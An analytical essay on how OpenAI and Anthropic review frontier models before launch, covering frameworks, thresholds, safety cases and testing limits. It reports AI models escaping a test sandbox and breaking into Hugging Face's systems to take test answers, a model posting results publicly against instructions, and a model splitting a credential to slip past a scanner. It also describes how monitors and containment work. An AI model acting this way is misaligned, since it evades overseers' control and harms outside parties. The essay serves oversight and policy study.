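# Safety review before launch at AI companies that say safety outranks profit: what procedural commitments can and cannot guarantee

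## What a safety-first promise says and what a launch review is

A launch review is the set of steps an AI company takes to judge a model's risks before releasing the model or putting it to wider use. A model is the trained system behind a product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Both companies run these reviews, and both tell the public that something matters to them as much as money or more. The review should enforce that promise, so someone in the process has to be able to hold back a dangerous model even when it is ready to sell. How much to expect of the review depends on what the company promised, and the two companies' promises differ more than they seem to.

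### The wording of the promise

OpenAI has made the firmest promise to put safety first. In late October 2025 it reached agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who allowed it to form a new business structure that made it easier to raise capital and make a profit. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, described the central part of those agreements as a promise that "decisions about safety and security must come before financial considerations".

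Anthropic words its promise more loosely. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, states, "Mitigating the risks from our models is a top priority for us". This wording leaves room for other top priorities, including growth.

Both companies are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, lists the interests the company has to balance. These are the financial interests of its stockholders, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the purpose in its certificate of incorporation, "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". A duty to balance these interests is weaker than a duty to rank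 one above the others. The legal form mainly gives directors more freedom to turn money down. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explained the difference using the sale of Twitter. Directors of an ordinary company who thought Elon Musk was the wrong owner would still have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing an offer so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations against the price.

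Google is an older and vaguer case. It printed its motto at the time, "Don't Be Evil", prominently in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale. The motto had no legal force and did not mention profit, and critics have since accused Google of abandoning it, as ABC News noted.

### What pulls the other way

The sums at stake are large. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) called this poor growth by the company's standards and linked it to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. So a few months of weaker products quickly affect revenue. On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed its initial public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. In *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, Ortutay (2026) called it the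 largest such offering on record and reported that OpenAI does not plan to list until 2027. Anthropic has also signed leases and other deals that require it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years, $70 billion of it within twelve months.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a company that has promised customers a delivery date and reserved the computing capacity. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief expects a revenue shortfall that quarter. Sharma, a member of international committees on AI standards and risk, suggests that boards work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve any launch. For Anthropic, ninety days' share of the $70 billion is roughly $17 billion, and Mowshowitz put the company's cash at $131 billion before the share sale. The delay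 probably would not bankrupt the company, particularly as its older models would continue to bring in revenue. It would hurt growth, the share price and employees whose targets depend on the launch.

Competition adds to the pressure on developers, and there is a safety argument for keeping up. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The company adds that this has not happened yet. The argument may well be right, but it makes the company harder to judge, because outsiders can't tell a launch meant to keep a careful developer at the front from one meant to keep its revenue growing. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that Chinese open-source models will probably tell users whatever they want to know, and that American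 companies that lose customers to them may start to rethink their own guardrails.

### Where the frameworks came from

Launch reviews at these companies follow a safety framework, a company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, says in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind. Four more joined them later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one. The European Union's legal requirements for general-purpose models began to apply in 2025, along with a code of practice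 whose signatories agree to define measurable tiers of risk. Since 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Before that, no law specifically required companies to follow their own frameworks.

A company can have a framework without committing to stop anything. METR found measures for safer release and some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks, but conditions for halting a release in only nine. Cohere, Magic and NVIDIA had none, although Magic and NVIDIA did set conditions for halting a model's development. METR made this count before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

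### A launch review from tests to monitoring

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the sequence most plainly. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three areas in which a model could contribute to such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

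First, staff run automated evaluations on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to learn what the model could do for a determined attacker. They compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two in each area. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help than the tools of 2021 did in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

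The results go into a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. If the model has crossed a threshold, a further report covers the safeguards, which are measures to reduce the model's risks, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it, limiting who gets access, and protecting it from theft. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or recommend stronger ones. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides whether to go ahead.

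The company publishes a system card with the release, which reports the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* lists the usual contents as safety evaluations, limits on performance, effects on society such as bias, and the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. Monitoring continues after launch. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard is not working as expected, it commits to checking the evidence and reassessing whether the safeguards are sufficient.

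Anthropic, by contrast, publishes system cards with new models but puts its overall judgement of risk in a separate Risk Report every three to six months. Internal experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve it. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. A launch can therefore fall between two Risk Reports, although Anthropic promises a separate analysis when a newly released model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public.

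### Four kinds of promise

Companies tend to use the word "safety" for several kinds of commitment. Distinguishing them is useful because each kind fails differently, and recognizing each failure requires different evidence.

A statement of priority ranks one aim above another. OpenAI's promise to put safety decisions before financial considerations is the clearest example. To break it, the company would have to recognise a risk and still decide on financial grounds. Because a breach depends on the reasons for a decision, proof would have to come from minutes, messages or witnesses. A harmful launch would not be enough to prove one, since the people who approved it may honestly have thought the risk was small. Anthropic's commitment to safety as "a top priority" is even harder to break, because Anthropic does not specify what safety outranks.

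Procedural commitments are promises that the company will take certain steps or consult certain people. OpenAI promises to run automated evaluations on every model its framework covers before release, and to send the results to the Safety Advisory Group. It would breach that promise if it released a covered model without running the tests, or if the group got the report a week after the launch. These promises are the easiest to audit because an auditor doesn't have to judge whether the tests were any good. Anthropic in effect concedes this, since it plans to commission an outside review of its own compliance about once a year and limits the review to procedure, "not substantive outcomes". But a company can take every promised step and still release a dangerous model. It can also argue that the commitment never covered a particular model, and at OpenAI the Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful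 cases.

A promise to meet a standard is about the result. Under the OpenAI framework, a model that reaches High capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. A company breaks a promise like this by releasing a model whose safeguards fall short, even if every review meeting took place on time. OpenAI's own staff assess whether the safeguards are sufficient, so an outsider who alleges a breach is usually disputing a judgement and can seldom point to a missed number. OpenAI's earlier framework left less room for judgement. As OpenAI described it in early 2025, the company scored each model's risk after safeguards and could release only those scoring "medium" or below. Staff still had to assign the score, but once they had recorded it as "high", the rule barred release.

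The last kind gives someone the power to stop a launch. At OpenAI a committee of the board has "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". The holder of such a power can leave it unused for years without breaking a promise. The power fails when management launches despite a stop order, or withholds the information the holder would need to give one. Disuse is much harder to interpret, because a committee that never stops a launch may have seen only safe launches, may have quietly got its way beforehand, or may not be looking very hard. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell O'Brien whether it had ever had to intervene.

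A company can keep its procedural commitments and still break its promise to put safety before money. Suppose tests put a new OpenAI model over the High threshold for biology, the Safety Advisory Group asks for another month's work on the safeguards, and the chief executive releases the model that week. The company has kept its procedural commitments, because the tests were run, the group gave its advice, and the framework allows leadership to reject that advice. Whether the model met the standard is in dispute, because the chief executive can reply that the existing safeguards were sufficient. The board committee had the papers and chose not to act, as it is free to do. To show that the company broke its promise to put safety before money, somebody would need evidence of why the chief executive did not wait the month.

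## Which models and uses are reviewed, and when

A launch review guarantees nothing about models or uses it doesn't cover. If a company's rules leave out small updates, the company can release one untested without breaking them. The review also guarantees nothing about harms the company chose not to track, or about anything that happens before the review. Timing has become the most pressing of these gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during an internal test, and OpenAI had never planned to launch the most capable of those models.

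### What OpenAI's framework covers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report covers the risk. For example, it covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It also covers agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that substantially extend what AI can do, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use.

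A change in how an existing model is released can trigger a new review. Suppose OpenAI has sold access to a model for months and then decides to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone could run a copy, train away its refusals and use it where OpenAI can't monitor it, so the earlier finding that the safeguards were sufficient would no longer apply. Letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) raises a similar but smaller problem.

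The framework also covers small updates, and small models that OpenAI makes from larger ones, if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This rule is a little circular, because somebody has to measure the increase before the rule applies, but the framework requires automated tests only for models it already covers. OpenAI probably tests most updates for commercial reasons, and those tests would show a jump in coding ability but would be less likely to show that an update had become better at troubleshooting work on a pathogen.

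When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The group knows the models better than an outsider would. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the results and recommendations. But OpenAI promises public disclosure only for major deployments, so outsiders would probably never learn that the group had decided the framework didn't cover a model.

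The framework excludes some harms for every model. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 it dropped persuasion from the framework based on these criteria and left it to its usage rules and misuse investigations. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. A model could therefore become far better at political manipulation without the framework requiring OpenAI to test that ability before launch.

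### High and Critical thresholds

The framework's two thresholds set different deadlines for safeguards. A model at the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development. This applies even if OpenAI never intends to release the model, because someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could cause harm by itself.

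In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. In AI research, a model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of Critical would be that, for several months, a generation's worth of model improvement took a fifth as long as it did in 2024.

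OpenAI also sets requirements that apply before a model at the High level is released. It requires stronger security during development to keep others from stealing the model. In cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before staff use it on a large scale. In biology, it requires security and, before external release, safeguards against misuse, but it has no equivalent rule about staff use.

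At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. It had not specified any when it published the framework in April 2025, and it expected to update the document before a model reached that level. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and AI policy advocates who regard OpenAI's restructuring as a loss for the public, points out that OpenAI classed its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity without having made that update. The campaign accepts that OpenAI slowed training and introduced protections, but says the company was improvising them. This criticism seems fair, because the rule lets OpenAI put off writing the standard until it needs one, when the people writing it have a nearly finished product waiting.

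### OpenAI's second framework and Anthropic's calendar

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It has a different scope, applying to models the company has released and "in some cases" to models that only its staff use. For staff use, it covers only the risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight, so that provision would not cover an employee who used an unreleased model to design a pathogen. The framework also allows for risk assessments during development and for decisions on whether development and internal use may continue. But it says that assessments "may" take place throughout a model's life, which commits OpenAI to very little about when they happen.

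Not For Private Gain calls this document a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. That is right about its coverage of unreleased models, but the newer document goes further on the size and kind of harm. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. It also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory and relies mainly on monitoring after release. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The campaigners worry that OpenAI will take its older promises less seriously if they are left out of the newer document, which carries legal penalties.

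Anthropic publishes its main assessment, the Risk Report, on a schedule. Each report covers every model the company has released by a cutoff date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers a model that only staff use if Anthropic decides that the model could pose risks, from sabotage by the AI itself or from automated research, that significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The test for internal models doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic may reasonably trust its staff more than the public, but a thief who stole an internal model could still use it to make such a weapon.

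When Anthropic decides that an internal model meets this test between reports, it has 30 days from that decision to publish an analysis, however long staff have already been using the model. Suppose staff start using a model on 1 March and Anthropic concludes on 20 March that its risks are significantly higher. The analysis would be due by 19 April, after seven weeks of use. The next Risk Report must explain how Anthropic decided to let staff use the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

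These are deadlines for telling the public. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves relevant development and deployment decisions, so someone may well examine the model before staff get it. A regular report also has the advantage that it can cover all the company's models together and doesn't have to be finished in launch week. But an analysis that arrives after seven weeks of use can't prevent harm during those weeks.

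### Harm before any launch: the Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got out, broke into Hugging Face's systems and took answers to the test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

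The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release the prototype, so a review tied to launch would never have covered it. Axios, in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), reported that the company had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation. This was reasonable, since the Preparedness Framework calls for testing a version of a model that hardly ever refuses. But it means that gathering evidence for a launch review can itself be a dangerous use of a model.

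Before the attack, OpenAI's staff made several decisions that could have changed its course. According to Not For Private Gain, a team noticed in May that agents working on separate tasks were communicating with one another, but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity connected it to the evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July. The company has acknowledged that its monitors of models' written reasoning did not run on these evaluations.

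The public record contains little about who reviewed any of this. Not For Private Gain does not establish whether the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can halt a release, took part in these decisions or knew of the earlier containment failures. OpenAI's disclosure mentions the committee only in connection with the subsequent investigation, which the committee oversaw. The company said it would review the findings with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group once the investigation was complete.

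The campaigners conclude that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack. The June advice may have looked better at the time, since the staff who gave it may not have realised how much the agents could do. Restarting the tests is harder to defend. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI began handling the matter as a security incident on 5 July. It resumed the tests two days later.

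The coverage rules may not have required a senior review at any of these points. OpenAI says it will bring a model under the framework during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage, so coverage at that stage depends heavily on those forecasts. The rule about large-scale staff use applies to models at the High threshold for cybersecurity, but it is unclear whether a test involving roughly 1,200 agents counts as staff use. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their models reached real organisations during evaluations.

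### Reviewing at release, before staff use or during training

A review at release takes the least work because the company tests only one finished model, and the results describe the model customers will get. It is also early enough to guard against malicious customers, who have no access until then. But it is too late to prevent theft during development, misuse by staff or an accident in testing. Reviewers also face the most commercial pressure at that point.

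Reviewing a model before staff start using it protects the company's own systems and anyone those systems can reach, but it gives reviewers less experience of the model to go on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. In one exercise, it posted results on a public website after staff had told it to post them only on an internal channel. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole work sessions and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases the safeguards missed to be minor.

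OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour, so testing has to include limited use. That is a good argument for giving a few employees access before millions of customers. But a review is still necessary before those employees start, because even this small trial affected people outside the company.

Reviews during training can catch the most dangers, including those from models that will never be sold. They also take more computing and time. eWeek estimates that OpenAI's controls require 20% more computing during development and expects longer waits between releases. OpenAI said after the July incident that its stricter controls would slow research. Training also keeps changing the model, so a reassuring result can soon be out of date. Reviewers have to repeat the tests or rely on containment that would hold even if the model had become more dangerous since the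 last test.

OpenAI has come to accept much of this burden. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's abilities as signs of growing risk. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for it, so it was not yet a binding rule.

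### The reviews OpenAI reported in November 2026

On 18 November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages in a model's life: research, use by staff and external release. To move to the next stage, a model has to pass a safety review that assesses both the model and its safeguards. The protections change as the model moves, as 日本時事新聞 explains in its summary of the document:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
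|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Everyday work outside those environments | Training to behave as intended, automated filters and monitoring |
| External release | Wide use by individuals and organisations | Training to behave as intended, automated filters and later investigation |

Giving staff access to a model is a large step because the model may then reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. Before doing so, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get past security restrictions, replays records of employees' coding sessions to see how it tends to behave, and checks how easily monitors can detect misconduct. It also sets up filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons, configured as they are for the public. Before external release, it runs more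 tests and reviews the alerts from the period of staff use.

The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The Preparedness Framework requires that the group get the test results before deployment, but the word "may" makes it unclear whether the group looks at every model before staff get it.

The three stages create two points for review, when a model leaves research and when it leaves the company. The prototype in the Hugging Face incident was still in research, so neither review would have come before the attack. During research OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring, both of which it has strengthened. It now trains frontier models without an internet connection, monitors all their output and can cut that output off within 35 seconds of an order to stop. On 20 September OpenAI found that a research model had gained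 limited internet access, and it paused some of its training as a result. This breach gives some idea of how well the monitoring works. The monitors detected the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. In July it had taken at least a week to discover that its models were attacking anyone.

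## The evidence a review works from

Reviewers work mostly from documents that their colleagues write. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, and the company has begun to develop safety cases for its training runs. Anthropic covers capabilities and safeguards in its Risk Report. None of these documents contains a score that settles the decision, so reviewers have to interpret the evidence. The quality of that evidence depends a good deal on how long the testers had to gather it.

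### OpenAI's Capabilities Report

The report starts from the automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. These tests measure proxies, because testers can't have novices make biological weapons to see whether a model helps them. For example, OpenAI tests whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures and use online tools to order materials. Staff choose an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, which is a score at which the model may have reached the High or Critical level. The report gives the results and anything that should change how the group interprets them, such as a fault in one of the tests.

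The group decides whether a model is at High by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a score above the indicative threshold doesn't automatically put it there. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which might mean a study in a real laboratory or having experts try to misuse the model. If every score is below its indicative threshold, the group may decide without further evidence.

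Reviewers have good reasons not to let a test score alone decide whether a model is safe to launch. A test can be badly designed, and OpenAI points out in its Frontier Governance Framework that some tests are informative in only one direction. A model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work probably can't guide a novice through making a weapon, but a model that answers them all may still be unable to. But reviewers can use their judgement to excuse a high score as easily as to distrust a low one. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold as a precaution, because it couldn't rule that out, but that doesn't oblige it to do so again. It also promises "appropriate safety margins" without saying how large they are.

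The attack on Hugging Face in July led to a dispute over one of these thresholds. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading the models seemed to have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. They had worked by themselves over a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits, which attack flaws unknown to the software's makers. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions on this point. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September after more tests, rated Astra Critical, making it the first model the company had placed at that level.

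OpenAI had therefore not placed GPT-5.6 Sol there, although Sol took part in the attack. OpenAI may have been right, because a more capable prototype also took part and the definition is demanding. But the framework doesn't specify how many hardened systems a model must be able to break into, or how well defended they must be.

Even a careful test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. OpenAI's testers use the highest settings and the best tools available, but the company still treats their results as a lower bound because someone may later get the model to do more. Reviewers have to estimate how much more, and OpenAI's estimate was too low before the July attack. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said monitoring was not running on the escaped model because the company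 had underestimated the model's abilities.

### OpenAI's Safeguards Report

The Safeguards Report should list the ways this release could lead to severe harm and match each one with safeguards. It should also cover how well the safeguards work, how much risk would remain and any notable limitations of the information.

OpenAI gives examples of claims a company might make about malicious users in such a report. The company might claim that these users can't get dangerous help from the model, which staff could support by measuring how much effort expert attackers need to get it. It might claim that monitors will stop misuse before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, with evidence that includes how quickly reviewers respond to alerts. Or it might claim that only trustworthy people will have access, which testers could check by trying to open new accounts after a ban. The company needs different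 arguments for a model that might cause harm by itself, for example that the model lacks the permissions to do so.

Staff set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. These thresholds are the closest thing to a pass mark in the process, but the framework gives no values for them, and meeting them all would not guarantee approval. The Safety Advisory Group still has to judge whether the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also considers what other companies have released, so it could approve safeguards that it would have rejected before a rival released a comparable model.

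OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on the model with the safeguards switched on. The 2025 framework calls this approach flawed and replaces it with a fuller assessment of each safeguard. The change was sensible, because a model can refuse every question on a standard test and still answer someone who spends a week trying to get past its safeguards.

OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing, because it can reuse what it built for earlier ones. Some of the evidence for a new model will then come from stress-testing an older one. A safeguard that held when attackers had little to gain from the older model may face more determined attackers when the new model offers them more.

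Under its newer framework, OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. This record could be very useful to an auditor. If OpenAI had written that its argument depended on nobody finding a general way around the model's refusals, and somebody then published one, the auditor could check what the company did next.

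### Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's report covers much of the same ground. For each threat, Anthropic commits to describing the test results, the safeguards, how effective they are, and the risk that remains. It also commits to giving an overall assessment and explaining whether the benefits to the world justify the risks. The items OpenAI lists for its Safeguards Report don't include benefits. Anthropic is more candid about the choice a company makes when it launches a model, but a company that expects enormous benefits from its models could use this approach to justify a great deal of risk.

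Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models make its own contribution relatively small. It promises either to keep its safeguards in line with what the report describes or to track and report the differences. It would generally report them in a later Risk Report, which could come six months after the one readers relied on.

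The policy sets few fixed pass marks. Anthropic says it can't yet specify precisely which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. In its recommendations for the industry, it instead asks developers for a "strong argument" and accepts that they may disagree widely about what a good one looks like.

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible reason. In the company's example, if developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, progress for the year is ninefold. At double speed, developers would make two years' progress in one, so progress for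 the year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

The arithmetic is clear, but the inputs are hard to measure. Staff would have to estimate how fast progress would have been without much help from AI, which becomes harder as AI does more of the work. They would also have to rule out other explanations for any speedup, such as a larger workforce. By this stage, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, so Anthropic recommends that developers consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

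### Safety cases

Reviewers who are given only test results have to work out for themselves why those results mean the model is safe. A safety case spells out the reasoning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a particular context, so a case made for one use doesn't carry over to another. Suppose a company claims that a model in training can't harm anyone outside. The claim might depend on the training environment staying isolated, on monitors detecting any breach, and on staff being able to stop the model in time. Each of these needs its own evidence, and a critic can challenge whichever looks weakest. If the company later gives the model internet access, the argument about isolation no longer applies.

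OpenAI's September guidelines cover training, so they don't replace the reports that reviewers receive before a launch. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the guidelines in detail for Chinese readers. They require a case that covers how staff train the model to behave as intended, contain it and monitor it. Staff should look for faulty training tasks that reward cheating, keep attacking their own containment to find weaknesses, and store records of the model's actions in a form nobody can alter. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert by a set deadline, training stops automatically. That rule leaves no room for holistic judgement, but it works only if the monitor is on and raises the alert.

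A member of another team then writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the safety case and separately estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders review the safety case, and the Safety and Security Committee has access to it. OpenAI is also supposed to have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone finds a new problem, such as a security flaw, that could undermine the safety case.

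The dissent report is probably the most valuable addition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't require anyone to argue against a Capabilities Report, and Anthropic seeks internal feedback on weaknesses without assigning one person to make the opposing case. Even with a dissent report, a colleague may hold back if the launch affects everyone's bonus. OpenAI is trying to counter this by including safety in the performance reviews of the senior staff responsible for training runs.

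It is too early to say how well any of this works. OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour. The programme also lost one of its leaders, Jasmine Wang, around the start of October, when OpenAI dismissed her and the other two signatories of the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak and Balesni. In November, OpenAI reported in its account of managing risk from training to deployment that it had introduced safety cases.

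### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Test results look more exact than any of these judgements, but even perfect results leave a lot of room for failure. Let p be the chance that a model fails on any one use. It passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a completely clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

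(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

With 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce about 10,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't rule out a rate close to 0.1%. To bring the limit down to one expected failure in 10 million uses, the company would need about 30 million clean tests.

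A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. Retraining the model to remove that failure would produce a slightly different model, so strictly speaking staff would have to start counting again.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If a company writes 100 scenarios and rewords each one 30 times, it has 3,000 tests, but the model may handle all the versions of a scenario in the same way. In the worst case, n is really 100 and the limit is about 3%. The calculation also assumes that whoever marks the tests notices every failure. If they miss half of the failures, the limit doubles.

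The figure of 10,000 failures also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what people will ask. If all 3,000 were requests for help with weapons, the limit would apply only to requests like those. Perhaps 1,000 of the 10 million uses would be of that kind, and 0.1% of those is a single failure. But people who want a weapon reword the request until something works, and then they can reuse that wording or share it. A failure rate from one-off requests could therefore be far too low for these users.

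OpenAI accepts that test conditions for models that work alone for long periods "will never perfectly match those they encounter in actual use". In one case, a scanner blocked OpenAI's long-running model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them later, so the scanner never detected the whole credential. A test that marked each step separately could have passed every one, because each could look acceptable by itself. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than in use, and Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

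Automation can increase the number of tests almost as far as a company's computing budget allows. It does much less to make the tests realistic, because someone has to think of the situations in which the model might fail, and that takes time.

### How long the tests get

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not specify a minimum testing period or how long before a launch the Safety Advisory Group must receive its reports. Managers therefore choose how much time to allow, often with a release date already in mind.

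In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. Employees told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for work that had previously taken months. Testers had six months to test GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with the reasoning model o3. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, including by automating tests.

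That reply is partly convincing. A machine can finish in an hour what used to take people a week, and six months of testing isn't necessarily better than two if the testers spend much of it waiting. In the framework it published that same month, OpenAI said it was releasing better models more often and so needed tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check those tests. But automation speeds up the deeper studies least, because experts need time to learn how a new model behaves and laboratory studies can go only as fast as the lab work allows. To show that automation had made up for the lost months, OpenAI would have to show that its quick tests catch most of what the slow ones used to catch.

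A newer account comes from New York Times reporters in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months before OpenAI's models escaped from their tests, two employees emailed top executives to warn about security. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The deadline was therefore a reason not to stop and make the tests safer, as well as leaving less time to find out whether a model was dangerous, as in the earlier accounts.

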